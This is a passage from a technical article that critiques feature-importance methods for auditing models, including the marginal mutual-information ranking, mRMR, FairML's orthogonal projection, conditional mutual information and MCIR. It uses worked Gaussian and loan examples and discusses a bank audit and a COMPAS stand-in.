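A copy of an input gets the same score as the original, and the original's score doesn't change. If a table contained ten copies of the income flag from the loan example, each would score 1 bit. The scores would add up to 10 bits, although the decision has an entropy of only 1 bit.

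Fröhlich and colleagues note that many other importance measures tend to spread an input's importance across everything correlated with it, which can make each input look weaker. The marginal ranking does not divide importance in this way.

Imperfect copies also inflate the sum of the scores. In the first Gaussian model, the scores of X1, X2 and X3 add up to 1.029 nats. Together, the three inputs carry only 0.896 nats of information about the output, because X2 adds none once X1 and X3 are known. Including the summary X4 raises the sum to 1.837 nats, but the joint information stays at 0.896.

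*Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation* (2014) gives an exact expression for the excess. It uses total correlation, TC, which is the sum of the inputs' separate entropies minus their joint entropy, and measures how strongly a group of variables depend on one another. For a set of inputs X,

I(X1;Q) + … + I(Xk;Q) − I(X1,…,Xk;Q) = TC(X) − TC(X|Q).

The last term is the dependence that remains between the inputs once the output is known. In the loan example, the two flags share 0.531 bits. Knowing the decision fixes the income flag, so no dependence remains. The excess is therefore the full 0.531 bits, which matches the earlier totals.

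The excess can also be negative. In the suppressor model it is 0.043 − 0.283, or −0.240 nats, because the inputs jointly carry more information than the sum of their separate scores. If a table contains both copies and suppressors, the two effects can offset each other, so an auditor cannot conclude that the inputs are free of redundancy just because the scores add up to about the joint information.

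Redundant copies also take up places in the ranking. Suppose the table for the first Gaussian model had ten columns like X2, each equal to 0.9 X1 plus its own independent noise. All ten would score 0.388 nats, and X3 would drop from third place to twelfth. An auditor who read only the top ten would see X1 and nine inputs that the model never uses.

Barut and colleagues give another, more extreme example, in which the response depends on two of 2,000 inputs, with a weight of 10 on the first and 1 on the last. The last input is independent of all the others, which have a correlation of 0.9 with one another. Each of the 1,998 unused inputs therefore has a covariance of 9 with the response, while the last input has a covariance of 1. If all the variables are normal, the marginal ranking puts the last input in 2,000th place, below every unused input.

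### Four distinct errors

Fan and Lv warned in 2008 that ranking inputs one at a time can place unimportant inputs above important ones and miss an important input altogether. It helps auditors to separate four errors.

| Error | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| An unused proxy outranks a used input | X2 and X3 in the first Gaussian model | 0.388 against 0.091 nats |
| An unused summary outranks every used input | X4 and X1 in the same model | 0.808 against 0.549 nats |
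| A used input gets no score | X2 in the suppressor model | 0 nats |
| Several inputs get full credit for the same information | Ten copies of the income flag | 10 bits for a 1-bit decision |

Some people would not count the first two as errors, since a proxy does carry information about the output and may deserve credit for it. The errors also need different fixes. Subtracting an input's overlap with others, as mRMR does, can move proxies and copies down the list, but it cannot raise an input that the model uses but whose score is zero. An auditor has to examine that input together with the others to find it, through conditional scores or by querying the model.

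## Does subtracting redundancy, as mRMR does, repair the ranking?

To repair the marginal ranking, Adebayo uses minimum redundancy, maximum relevance (mRMR), which often moves proxies the model doesn't use down the list. But mRMR can also rank an input the model does use below a column of random numbers.

### How mRMR works

Chris Ding and Hanchuan Peng introduced mRMR in 2003 to choose a small set of genes that could distinguish one type of tissue from another. Their data came from microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. The genes with the highest individual scores often carried much the same information, so a short list of them wasted places on near-duplicates.

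Peng, Fuhui Long and Ding gave the method a theoretical basis in 2005, in *Feature selection based on mutual information*. Ideally, they wanted the set of columns that jointly depends most strongly on the target. Joint dependence is difficult to measure directly, so mRMR approximates it using only pairs of variables. They reported that mRMR improved classification accuracy.

To rank a model's inputs, an auditor uses the model's output Q as the target.

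1. Put the input with the highest I(X;Q) first.
2. For every remaining input, calculate its relevance, I(X;Q), and subtract its average mutual information with the inputs already chosen.
3. Add the input with the highest result to the list, and repeat the second step until none remain.

If S is the set of inputs already chosen and |S| is their number, the score of a remaining input Xk is

I(Xk;Q) − (1/|S|) Σ I(Xk;Xi), summed over the inputs Xi in S.

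Ranking twenty inputs takes at most 210 estimates, twenty for relevance and one for each of the 190 pairs of inputs. Other measures of dependence can replace mutual information. Peng's *mRMR Feature Selection (using mutual information computation)* suggests correlation or an F-test, among others.

### Where the order improves

In the first Gaussian model of the previous section, Q = X1 + 0.5 X3 + N, and X2 is an unused proxy for X1. The marginal ranking puts X2 above X3. With mRMR, X1 still comes first, with a score of 0.549 nats. X1 and X2 share 0.830 nats, while X3 shares nothing with either of them, so the next round gives

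- X2: 0.388 − 0.830 = −0.442
- X3: 0.091 − 0 = 0.091.

X3 takes second place, and the order is now X1, X3, X2, with both used inputs above the unused one.

The improvement is larger when the table contains many proxies. With ten columns like X2, the marginal ranking puts X3 in twelfth place. Once mRMR has selected X1, each of those ten columns scores −0.442, so mRMR puts X3 second.

This is no coincidence. If X2 is only a proxy for X1, the data processing inequality limits its relevance to the information it shares with X1:

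I(X2;Q) ≤ I(X2;X1).

Its score in the second round, after X1 is chosen, therefore can't be above zero. Any input that scores above zero in that round must carry some information about the output that X1 lacks. That does not prove the model uses the input, because it could be a proxy for another one.

### The penalty weakens as the list grows

The guarantee holds only in the second round. From the third round on, mRMR averages a candidate's overlap over all the chosen inputs, including those unrelated to it. Once X3 is chosen, X2's penalty halves to 0.415 nats and its score rises to −0.027.

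Suppose the table also has a column of random numbers, R, which the model does not use. R has no relevance and no overlap, so it always scores zero and takes third place. The penalty on X2 then falls to a third of 0.830, or 0.277 nats.

| Place | Input | Score when chosen (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X1 | 0.549 |
| 2 | X3 | 0.091 |
| 3 | R | 0 |
| 4 | X2 | 0.111 |

mRMR chooses X2 last, but X2 has a higher score than X3 because the two scores come from different rounds with different penalties. An auditor should therefore rank inputs by the order in which mRMR chose them. Sorting by score would reproduce the marginal ranking: X1, X2, X3, R. Adebayo describes ranking the inputs in FairML by their mRMR scores, which risks this mistake.

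The order of selection can also go wrong. Let the model use two more independent inputs, so that

Q = X1 + 0.5 X3 + 0.5 X5 + 0.1 X6 + N.

After mRMR has chosen X1, X3 and X5, X2, a proxy that the model doesn't use, scores 0.308 − 0.277 = 0.032, while X6, which the model does use, scores 0.003. X2 therefore takes fourth place, ahead of X6. The penalty on a proxy for any one input shrinks as the model has more unrelated inputs.

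### The first choice has no penalty

mRMR has no redundancy to subtract in its first round, so the input that ranks first by mutual information alone also ranks first in mRMR, even if the model doesn't use it. This happened with X4, the credit bureau's rating, which summarizes X1 and X3 and has 0.808 nats of mutual information with the output. X4 also distorts the later rounds.

| Input | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
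|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | −0.184 | 0.183 (chosen) | |
| X2 | −0.100 | 0.144 | −0.051 (chosen) |
| X3 | −0.016 (chosen) | | |

The final order is X4, X3, X1, X2. Compared with the marginal ranking, X3 has moved above the proxy X2, but X1 has fallen from second to third even though it has the largest weight in the model. X1 drops because the rating contains so much of the same information. If the table included the random column R, R would rank second, ahead of both inputs that the model uses.

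### A used input can fall below random numbers

mRMR can also spoil an order that was correct. Keep X1 and X2 with their correlation of 0.9, and let the model be

Q = X1 − 0.5 X2 + N,

where N again has a variance of 0.25. The model now uses both inputs. The output has a variance of 0.6, and its covariances with X1 and X2 are 0.55 and 0.4, so the inputs score 0.351 and 0.155 nats. A column of random numbers scores zero. The marginal ranking is therefore right: X1, X2, then the random column.

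After choosing X1, mRMR gives X2 a score of 0.155 − 0.830 = −0.675. The random column still scores zero, so it takes second place. If the table held ten such columns, mRMR would choose five of them before X2's penalty shrank enough for X2 to be chosen.

Changing the weight on X2 in the same model shows what the score responds to.

| Weight on X2 | Relevance of X2 | Penalty | Score after X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
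| −0.5 | 0.155 | 0.830 | −0.675 |
| 0 | 0.522 | 0.830 | −0.308 |
| 0.5 | 0.848 | 0.830 | 0.018 |

X2 scores lower when the model subtracts it than when the model doesn't use it. A positive weight must exceed 0.47 for X2 to score higher than random numbers.

The penalty is 0.830 in every row because it depends only on the input columns, so it would be the same for any other model. It shows that two inputs overlap, but not which of them the model uses. Only the relevance term depends on the output, and relevance had already misled the auditor.

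The problem is clearest when a model uses two correlated inputs equally. If Q = 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 + N, both inputs have a relevance of 0.697 nats, and which one ranks first depends on chance variation in the data. The other then scores −0.133. Two auditors with different samples could reach opposite conclusions about which input is important, and each would rank the input they placed second below random numbers.

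None of this matters much to someone choosing genes for a diagnostic test. If two genes carry the same information, it makes little difference which one the test includes, and better classification shows that the chosen set works well. But an auditor needs to know which of two such inputs the model uses, and mRMR's record in feature selection is not evidence that it can identify that input. Some related methods replace the redundancy penalty with conditional information, which, unlike the penalty, takes the output into account.

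### FairML's four rankings

Adebayo did not rely on mRMR alone. FairML scores each input by four methods and combines the results.

| Method | How it scores an input |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | By the change in the model's performance once the input's linear influence is gone |
| mRMR | By relevance minus average overlap |
| LASSO | By the size of the input's coefficient in a linear regression that shrinks small coefficients to zero |
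| Random forest | By how much the input contributes to a large set of decision trees |

For the LASSO and the random forest, FairML fits a new model that predicts the black box's output. The LASSO scores come from repeating the regression on many random samples of the rows, which makes the coefficients more stable. For the random forest, the thesis describes two possible measures, one based on how near the top of the trees an input appears and the other on how much accuracy falls when the input's values are shuffled.

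FairML rescales each method's scores and shows them in a bar chart, with a fifth chart for the combined scores. It was meant for analysts and policymakers without much training in statistics, who could upload a table to a website and get a report. Adebayo expected projection and LASSO to handle linear dependence between inputs, and mRMR and random forests to pick up nonlinear interactions.

### The projection algorithm

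Orthogonal projection, the thesis's own contribution, was designed for correlated inputs. Adebayo argues that deleting a column is not enough to remove the information it holds from a model's data. If an auditor deletes gender but keeps income and education, those columns may still carry information about gender. Orthogonal projection removes the linear part of that information too.

1. Measure the model's performance on the original table, using mean squared error for numbers or accuracy for decisions. Call the result b.
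2. Pick an input xi and delete its column.
3. Replace every other column xj with xj − [(xi·xj)/(xi·xi)] xi. The dot means multiplying the two columns row by row and adding up the products. The new column is orthogonal to xi, so its own product with xi is zero.
4. Run the model on the new table and measure its performance again. Call the result b′.
5. Score xi by the absolute difference between b and b′.
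6. Restore the table and repeat for the next input.

To capture some nonlinear dependence, FairML can also add transformed columns, such as logarithms, powers, sines and products of two inputs. If the auditor can't query the model, *Iterative Orthogonal Feature Projection for Diagnosing Bias in Black-Box Models* recommends training a substitute on the recorded inputs and outputs, then querying the substitute.

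The published steps produce a table with one column too few for the model, so the auditor has to decide what to put in the missing column. They also don't subtract each column's mean first. Without that step, the algorithm gives two independent columns, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, a correlation of −0.45.

### Projection repeats the marginal ranking's mistake

We can calculate the effect of projection exactly for the first Gaussian model, assuming the auditor can query the model, fills the deleted column with its mean of zero, and measures squared error against the model's own output. The noise N adds the same amount to the error before and after projection, so it cancels out.

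Removing X1 takes the X1 term out of the output, which changes the error by 1. Removing X3 takes out 0.5 X3, which changes the error by 0.25. When the auditor removes X2, the algorithm also replaces X1 with X1 − 0.9 X2. Because the model uses X1, this changes the output by 0.9 X2 and the error by 0.81.

| Input | Weight in the model | Projection score |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 0 | 0.81 |
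| X3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The unused X2 again outranks X3. Filling the deleted column with random values instead of zeros raises X1's score to 2 and X3's to 0.5 but leaves X2's at 0.81, still in second place.

The same thing happens for any linear model. Let f be the column of outputs without noise, and assume every column has an average of zero. Projecting out xi changes the output by

[(xi·f)/(xi·xi)] xi,

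which is the part of f that a straight-line prediction from xi would explain. The average square of this change is ρ² times the variance of f, where ρ is the correlation between xi and f. Projection therefore ranks the inputs of a linear model by their squared correlation with its output. If the inputs and output are jointly normal, this is the same order as the marginal ranking, and the auditor could have found it from the recorded table without querying the model. A suppressor that is uncorrelated with the output scores zero here too.

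An auditor who changed only the X2 column would have seen no effect on the output. Projection doesn't show this because it also changes X1.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the purpose of the audit. Someone who wants to know how strongly gender is linked to a model's output, directly or through other columns, has good reason to remove the gender-linked information in those columns too. But Adebayo's stated aim was to find the weight a model gives to each input, and projection cannot do this when the inputs are correlated.

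A later example raises the same difficulty. In a 2017 blog post about the released FairML library, Adebayo audited a stand-in for COMPAS, a proprietary tool that estimates defendants' risk of reoffending. The stand-in was a logistic regression fitted to data that the news organization ProPublica had collected on about 7,000 people in a Florida county.

The number of prior offences had the largest score, 0.36, followed by being African American, at 0.23. Race had ranked lower relative to other attributes in ProPublica's regressions. Adebayo concluded that accounting for correlation between the inputs strengthened ProPublica's claim of bias.

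The higher place for race does not establish that. If race was correlated with prior offences in this data, projecting out race would also have altered the prior offences column, and race would have received credit for part of the effect of prior offences. The score may fairly summarise how race and the risk rating are linked, but it does not separate the use of race from the use of criminal history. Adebayo pointed out that firm conclusions about COMPAS would require access to the real model.

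### The simulations used independent inputs

In the thesis, Adebayo tested FairML on artificial models whose true weights were known. Each model was a linear function of 20 inputs, with weights drawn at random between 1 and 50, plus noise. Adebayo added up to ten nuisance inputs with a weight of zero, generated 10,000 rows of data for each model, and repeated this for more than 10,000 models.

Kendall's rank correlation measured how well FairML's ranking matched the ranking by true weight. It is the share of input pairs that the two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed ones score −1.

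| Noise variance | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | All four methods do well, and the combined ranking matches the true one |
| 1 | Slightly lower scores, with the combined ranking almost exact |
| 8 | The combined ranking is still almost exact |
| 100 | All four methods do worse, LASSO is best by a small margin, and combining no longer helps |

Adebayo found it hard to call any method better than the others at the first three levels. At the highest level, Adebayo suggested giving LASSO more weight, because a simple average of the four methods is sensitive to outliers.

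All the inputs in these simulations were independent, so the true overlap between any two of them is zero. Apart from sampling error, mRMR therefore has nothing to subtract and gives the same ranking as the marginal one. Projection leaves the other columns almost unchanged. The results show that the methods work where the marginal ranking already works. They do not test whether mRMR or projection can handle redundant inputs, which is the reason these two methods were included.

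The noise levels were also low relative to the output's variance. A weight drawn evenly between 1 and 50 has an average square of about 850, so twenty inputs give the output a variance of around 17,000. Noise with a variance of 100 adds about 0.6% to this. The thesis reports that noise hurt all four methods, which is surprising for such a small amount, and noise alone may not explain it.

In a separate experiment, projection's rank correlation was about 15% higher when FairML could query the model directly than when it had to query a substitute it had trained itself. Adebayo attributes the gap to differences between the substitute and the real model.

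The 15% therefore measures the effect of an imperfect substitute when the inputs are independent. With redundant inputs the effect could be worse, because a substitute can reproduce the output closely while using a different input. On any data where two columns are identical, a substitute that uses one is indistinguishable from a model that uses the other. FairML checks for duplicate columns, but near-duplicates cause almost the same problem.

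### The audit of a European bank

Adebayo also applied FairML to two models from a large European bank. One set credit limits and the other estimated the probability that a customer would default. The table recorded the income, age, assets, marital status, gender, employment and education of 400,000 customers, along with the outputs of both models.

In the combined ranking for credit limits, income came first, followed by age and assets. For the probability of default, the top three were income, a college education and age. The columns for male and female came last in both rankings. Adebayo concluded that the models placed little weight on gender and that an analyst using FairML would clear the bank of wrongdoing.

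That conclusion may be correct, but this audit cannot establish it. Nobody outside the bank knew the models' true weights, so there was nothing to check the rankings against. Adebayo had the models' recorded outputs but could not query the models, so the projection scores describe a substitute for them.

mRMR is also a poor choice for clearing a model of discrimination. If gender is correlated with income, employment or marital status, mRMR subtracts that overlap from gender's score whether or not the model uses gender. An auditor who reads a low mRMR rank as evidence of fairness could miss a protected characteristic precisely because it is tied to other inputs.

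The other three methods offer better support, since Adebayo reports that they also gave gender consistently low scores. A low projection score suggests that gender had little linear association with the outputs, directly or through other columns. But the model could still have used gender to offset differences in the other inputs.

### How the software estimates mutual information

FairML calculates its mRMR scores with the R package mRMRe, which is still in use. RDocumentation (2026) lists a version published in September 2026 and 2,867 downloads a month.

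The *mRMRe* package calculates a correlation coefficient ρ and converts it to mutual information with the formula for jointly normal variables, −½ ln(1 − ρ²), rather than estimating mutual information from the full distribution of the data (De Jay, Papillon-Cavanagh and colleagues, 2023). The result is right for the Gaussian examples, but for other numeric data it can be no better than the correlation. In the earlier example of Q = X1², the ordinary correlation is zero, and so is the package's estimate. A user can choose a rank correlation instead, which handles curved relationships that always rise or always fall but still misses the effect of age in a model that approves only middle-aged people.

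Adebayo included mRMR in FairML partly because mutual information can detect nonlinear relationships. mRMR largely loses that advantage when this package runs it on numeric inputs. The thesis's simulations could not have revealed this, because they used only linear models with normally distributed inputs.

For two categorical columns, the package instead uses Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1 and can detect relationships that neither rise nor fall steadily. But the formula for converting association to mutual information is inaccurate for Cramér's V. In the loan example, Cramér's V between the home flag and the decision is 0.8, which the formula converts to 0.511 nats, or 0.737 bits, while the correct value is 0.531 bits. The income flag matches the decision perfectly, so its estimate is infinite, while its true score is 1 bit.

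### What a negative score means

In both bank audits, the gender columns had negative mRMR scores. Adebayo interpreted these scores as a negative impact of gender on the credit limit model and a large negative effect on the default model.

The package's manual, *Parallelized Minimum Redundancy, Maximum Relevance (mRMR)* (De Jay, Papillon-Cavanagh and colleagues, 2023), defines the score differently, as an input's mutual information with the target minus its average mutual information with the inputs already selected. Under this definition, a negative score means only that the input's overlap with the selected inputs is larger than its relevance to the target. It does not show that being male or female lowers the output, because mutual information has no direction, or that the model would do better without gender.

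A large overlap is likely because the table records gender in two columns, one for male and one for female. If every customer belongs to exactly one category, each column is the reverse of the other, so their correlation is −1 and the formula gives an infinite value. The package's examples print "Inf" for a numeric variable compared with itself, where the correlation is 1.

In practice, rounding can leave ρ² just below 1. In double-precision arithmetic, the computed mutual information could then be as high as about 18 nats, which would exceed any realistic relevance even after averaging over a dozen inputs. Whichever gender column mRMR chose second would receive this penalty.

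The charts fit this explanation fairly well. The axis for the default model's mRMR scores extends to roughly −1,000, although FairML, according to the thesis, scales scores to between −100 and 100. An overlap far larger than any input's relevance could produce such a value. The axis for the credit limit model reaches only −40, but the scores in each chart may be relative to the top input's score. If income carried much more information about credit limits than about default, the same penalty would look much smaller in the credit limit chart.

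This is an inference from the package's documentation, and the thesis doesn't report the raw scores that would settle it. It also explains the score of only one of the two gender columns. The column chosen first could not have been penalized for overlapping with the other, so its negative score must have come from overlap with marital status, employment or other inputs.

In one version of the package, the function that returns the scores uses a matrix that a code comment describes as containing correlations, which can be negative. If FairML used a version that behaved this way, a negative score might also partly reflect the direction of a correlation, and two opposite columns would raise each other's scores instead of lowering them.

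An auditor can avoid the problem for gender by keeping only one of the two columns, since the other adds no information. Marital status is harder to fix because it has more than two categories. If 45% of customers are married, 45% are single and the rest are divorced, the married and single columns have a correlation of −0.82, and the package would estimate their overlap at 0.553 nats. Treating marital status as a single variable with three values would remove this penalty, but the package accepts only ordered categories, and married, single and divorced have no natural order.

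## Does conditioning on the other inputs repair it?

Unlike mRMR's redundancy penalty, conditional mutual information takes the model's output into account. An auditor can score each input by

I(Xi;Q | all the other inputs).

*Null importance* (2026), a paper on what it means for an input to be irrelevant, calls an input conditionally null when this score is zero. It describes conditional relevance as one of the most widely used notions of importance in statistical learning.

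### Unused inputs always score zero

Once the auditor knows all the inputs that a model uses, only the noise N can still change the output. If N is unrelated to the inputs, an unused input carries no information about N and scores zero, however strongly it is correlated with the other inputs. A positive score therefore proves that the model uses that input. In the marginal ranking, a positive score proves this only when the inputs are independent.

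For a linear model with normal inputs, the score has a simple formula. Let b be an input's weight, v the variance of that input that the other inputs leave unexplained, and σ² the variance of the noise. For someone who knows the other inputs, the output has a variance of b²v + σ². Learning the last input reduces this to σ², so the score is

½ ln(1 + b²v/σ²).

In the running Gaussian example, X2 explains 81% of the variance of X1, which leaves v = 0.19 for X1. X3 is independent of the others, so its v is 1.

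| Input | Weight in the model | Marginal score (nats) | Conditional score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 0.549 | 0.283 |
| X2 | 0 | 0.388 | 0 |
| X3 | 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.347 |

The unused proxy, X2, now ranks last with a score of zero. X3 scores higher than before because conditioning on X1 removes variation that hid X3's effect. But X3 also ranks above X1, which has twice its weight. X2 already reveals most of X1, so X1 adds little once X2 is known.

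If the table did not contain X2, X1 would score 0.805 nats and X3 would still score 0.347. Adding X2, which the model ignores, cuts X1's score by almost two thirds and reverses the order. The order reverses whenever the correlation between X1 and X2 is above 0.866.

The amount of noise does not affect the order, since the input with the larger b²v always scores higher. But with no noise, every input that a linear model uses scores infinity unless the other inputs determine it. The scores then show which inputs the model uses but cannot rank them.

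Conditioning also finds inputs that the model uses but the marginal ranking misses. In the suppressor model, Q = X1 − 0.9 X2 + N, X2 has a marginal score of zero but a conditional score of 0.240 nats. In the exclusive-or model, the score of each of the two flags rises from zero to 1 bit. These gains include synergy as well as unique information, so a conditional score does not measure only what an input contributes by itself.

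The unused summary X4, which came first in the marginal ranking, also falls to zero. But conditioning on X4 removes most of the used inputs' scores too, leaving X1 with 0.073 nats and X3 with 0.077 when all four columns are in the table. The four scores add up to 0.151 nats, although the inputs jointly carry 0.896, because the conditional scores leave out nearly all the shared information that the marginal scores counted several times.

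### Exact copies both score zero

Suppose a model depends only on X1 and the table also contains an exact copy of X1. Once the copy is known, X1 adds no information about the output, so it scores zero. The copy scores zero for the same reason. Every column in the table could then score zero, even though the output depends on X1.

The same thing happens to any column that the others determine. If a table lists salary, other income and total income, each of the three scores zero. The male and female columns in Adebayo's bank audit would also score zero if every customer belonged to exactly one category, whether or not the bank's models used gender.

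Near-copies have almost the same effect. In the running example, X1 would score 0.038 nats if its correlation with X2 were 0.99, and 0.004 nats if the correlation were 0.999. A lender that wanted to hide its use of an input could therefore add a near-copy to the table it gave the auditor.

*Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) proposes the opposite requirement, that when the aim is to explain data, adding a redundant column should not change the importance of the existing columns. In one simulation, the response is x1 + x2, and a third column is x1 plus a little noise. By this requirement, x1 and x2 should stay equally important. The paper's method, used with linear regression, gives them approximately equal scores.

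Conditional scores fail this test badly. If we add noise of variance 0.25 to the response, to keep the scores finite, and noise of variance 0.01 to the near-copy, x2 scores 0.805 nats and x1 scores 0.019. The marginal ranking passes because each score depends only on one input column and the output, but it also gives the near-copy a high score.

A score of zero for a copy correctly shows that nothing would be lost without that column, but it doesn't show whether the model reads the column or whether outcomes are equal across groups. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) warns that importance conditional on all other inputs is unsuitable for judging whether an input is associated with the target on its own. In the loan example, the home flag has a conditional score of zero, yet the model approves 90% of homeowners and 10% of everyone else.

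An auditor who can run the model faces the same choice. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) proposes swapping the values of one input only between records that agree on the others, and measuring how much worse the fixed model performs. In the paper's example, a model predicts promotion from age and wealth, and swapping wealth between people of the same age would show how much the model relies on information that only wealth provides. If the table also held an exact copy of the input, the swaps would change nothing, because records that agree on the copy also agree on the input.

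### Conditioning on the inputs already chosen

The auditor can also build the ranking one input at a time, scoring each candidate by its mutual information with the output, conditional on only the inputs already chosen. *Efficient High-Order Interaction-Aware Feature Selection Based on Conditional Mutual Information* (Shishkin, Bezzubtseva and colleagues, 2016) describes this score as a "north star" for most methods that choose inputs by mutual information, including mRMR.

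In the running example, X1 comes first with 0.549 nats. Once X1 is known, X3 adds 0.347 nats and X2 adds nothing, so the order is X1, X3, X2. By the chain rule, the three scores add up to 0.896 nats, the information the inputs jointly carry about the output. The stepwise score also corrects an mRMR error. For the model Q = X1 − 0.5 X2 + N, mRMR ranked X2 below a column of random numbers, but once X1 is known, X2 adds 0.087 nats and the random column adds none.

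But as with mRMR, the first choice comes from the marginal ranking, so the unused summary X4 ranks first if the table includes it. X1 then adds only 0.011 nats and X3 0.077. If two columns are identical, the procedure gives all the credit to whichever it picks first.

Both versions of conditioning also need a lot of data. With twenty yes/no inputs, the other nineteen can take 524,288 combinations of values, more than the number of customers in Adebayo's bank data. Shishkin and colleagues point out that the problem grows exponentially, so practical methods use approximations. One such method conditions on each chosen input separately and keeps the lowest result. mRMR is cruder because it leaves out the term that measures how two inputs overlap once the target is known.

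### MCIR conditions on a few neighbours

Sengupta and colleagues take another approach in their 2026 paper on the Mutual Correlation Impact Ratio (MCIR). They condition each input only on a small group of inputs that are strongly related to it, which they call its neighbourhood. Let

- U be the information that the input adds about the output once the neighbours are known
- H be the information that the neighbours carry about the output without the input.

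The score is

MCIR = 2U/(2U + H).

The score runs from 0 to 1. An input scores 0 if it adds no information about the output beyond what its neighbours carry, and 1 if it adds some and its neighbours carry none. The factor of two changes the scores but not the ranking, which depends only on the ratio of U to H.

The procedure chooses the neighbours in four steps.

1. For each input, list the other inputs whose correlation with it is at least 0.60 in either direction, and keep at most six. The paper uses other measures of dependence in some experiments.
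2. Form neighbourhoods of increasing size from the top of each list.
3. For each size, recompute the whole ranking on many random resamples of the data. Add up three penalties: one for disagreement between the rankings, one for dependence on inputs left out of the neighbourhoods, and a small one for size.
4. Use the size with the lowest total for every input.

On simulated data, this procedure chose a single neighbour for each of the 48 combinations of sample size and penalty weights that Sengupta and colleagues tried. They note that this does not show one neighbour is the best choice.

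### An input without neighbours gets the top score

The paper illustrates MCIR with the same model as the running example. X1 and X2 are each other's neighbours, and X3 has none because it is independent of both.

| Input | Neighbour | U (nats) | H (nats) | MCIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | X2 | 0.161 | 0.388 | 0.453 |
| X2 | X1 | 0 | 0.549 | 0 |
| X3 | None | 0.091 | 0 | 1 |

MCIR removes the unused proxy but puts X3 far above X1. The normalisation causes this, since ranking by U alone would give the order X1, X3, X2. X3 has no neighbours, so H is zero and its score is 2U/2U, which is 1 for any positive U. If X3 had a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.5, it would carry only 0.00004 nats about the output and would still score 1.

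Real data makes this worse, because the estimated mutual information of an unrelated column of random numbers is usually slightly above zero, even though the column's true score is zero. If the column has no neighbours, its estimated MCIR is then 1, and it ties for first place.

Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that an empty neighbourhood gives a degenerate score and exclude this case from their comparisons of rankings. But their procedure uses an empty neighbourhood when no other input passes the correlation screen, so an auditor who followed it could get a degenerate score in any table with a fairly isolated input.

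Forcing every input to have a neighbour does not restore the right order in the running example. X3 scores 0.537 with X2 as its neighbour and 0.558 with X1 as its neighbour, both above X1's score of 0.453.

### The wrong neighbours can credit an unused input

Conditioning on all the other inputs guarantees a score of zero for an unused input. Conditioning on a few of them does not.

The summary X4 = X1 + 0.5 X3 + noise shows why. X1 and X2 pass the screen because their correlations with X4 are 0.88 and 0.79, but X3, at 0.44, does not. Given X1, X4 still provides a good deal of information about X3 and therefore about the output. X4 scores 0.495, higher than X1's 0.453, although the model never uses X4.

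A larger neighbourhood makes the ranking worse. If each input may have two neighbours, X1's are X2 and X4, which together already provide nearly all the information X1 could add. X1's score drops to 0.013, while X4's stays at 0.495.

Sengupta and colleagues report a related failure of their own method, MCIR. They simulate an output that depends on three columns, one of which is the product of two independent variables plus noise, and add 25 columns of pure noise. A correlation screen does not connect the product to the variables that form it. Over 30 runs, the top five inputs by MCIR include on average 61% of the three columns the output directly depends on, while the top five by plain mutual information include all three every time.

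The paper attributes this mainly to the choice of neighbours. The normalisation may also contribute, because noise columns without neighbours could tie for the top score.

### The redundancy test

MCIR's main evidence comes from a simulation of household electricity use. The target depends on four inputs: base load, heating and cooling, the fridge, and solar power. Base load has the largest coefficient. The researchers train a model to predict the target, then add as many as 40 noisy copies of base load to the table and measure how much the ranking of the four original inputs changes.

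Their measure of instability is 1 minus Kendall's rank correlation between the rankings before and after the copies were added. It is 0 if the order stays the same, 2 if it reverses, and averages 1 if the new order is random.

| Copies added | Plain mutual information | MCIR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 1.27 | 0.47 |
| 40 | 1.33 | 0.53 |

With five copies, plain mutual information is more stable than MCIR, but with ten or more it is much less stable. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that MCIR better preserves the order of the original inputs at higher redundancy.

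Plain mutual information, however, should not have changed. The fridge's score depends only on the fridge column and the output, and adding other columns affects neither if the model and the rows stay the same. The instability should therefore be zero at every level.

Estimation error alone seems unlikely to explain instability values around 1.33. It could move the scores if the researchers drew new rows each time, but it would tend to shuffle the order, and these values are worse than a random order. If base load ranked first both before and after the copies were added, three of the six pairs of inputs would keep their order, and the instability could not exceed 1. So in a typical run, base load either lost first place or never held it.

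The other possibility is that the researchers trained a new model for each enlarged table, which would change the output. The main text describes the model as fixed. An appendix reports a similar test and specifies that "each fitted model is held fixed" while the methods score it. That rules out a different model for each method but not for each number of copies. Even retraining would not fully explain the result, because a new model that predicted the same target well should have an output closely related to base load.

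The appendix also reports a different result for MCIR, whose instability on the same simulated benchmark is exactly zero from one copy to 32. This version of the test fixes the order of the copies and the rule for ties, and it omits plain mutual information, so it cannot explain the jump from 0 to 1.33.

So the test is weak evidence that MCIR ranks inputs more reliably.

The appendix also measures how much credit the copies receive. With eight copies, MCIR leaves 85% of the group's credit with the original column, compared with 39% for a method that shuffles one column at a time and 15% for TreeSHAP, which divides credit for predictions among the inputs of tree-based models. But a model trained on a table with eight near-copies may well use some of them, and then leaving the credit with the original would be wrong. Sengupta and colleagues also caution that MCIR cannot identify the original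 among exact copies without outside information.

### Other methods on simulated data

Another comparison uses an output that depends on the same four inputs, in a table that also contains correlated proxies and noise columns. It includes two established methods. Leave-one-out retrains a predictor without each input in turn and measures how much its error grows. Shapley effects divide the output's explained variance among the inputs.

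| Method | Share of the four real inputs in the top four | Share of credit given to proxies | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCIR | 0.825 | 0.013 | 0.07 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.775 | 0.009 | 1.80 |
| Shapley effects | 0.375 | 0.661 | 14.34 |

MCIR and the much older leave-one-out method both give almost no credit to proxies. MCIR's advantage here is speed. A version of leave-one-out that averages over regions of the data found slightly more of the real inputs than MCIR, with a score of 0.850.

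The proxies have a 66% share under Shapley effects partly because the method is designed to split credit among correlated inputs. Some of that share may also be estimation error, since the approximation used in the test gave some inputs negative contributions. Sengupta and colleagues treat the methods as answers to different questions and do not call any of them correct.

### Mixed results on real data

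Nobody knows the right ranking for the paper's real datasets, so the researchers use deletion tests. They neutralise the top-ranked inputs and measure how quickly a fixed model's performance falls. A fast fall suggests that the model relies on those inputs.

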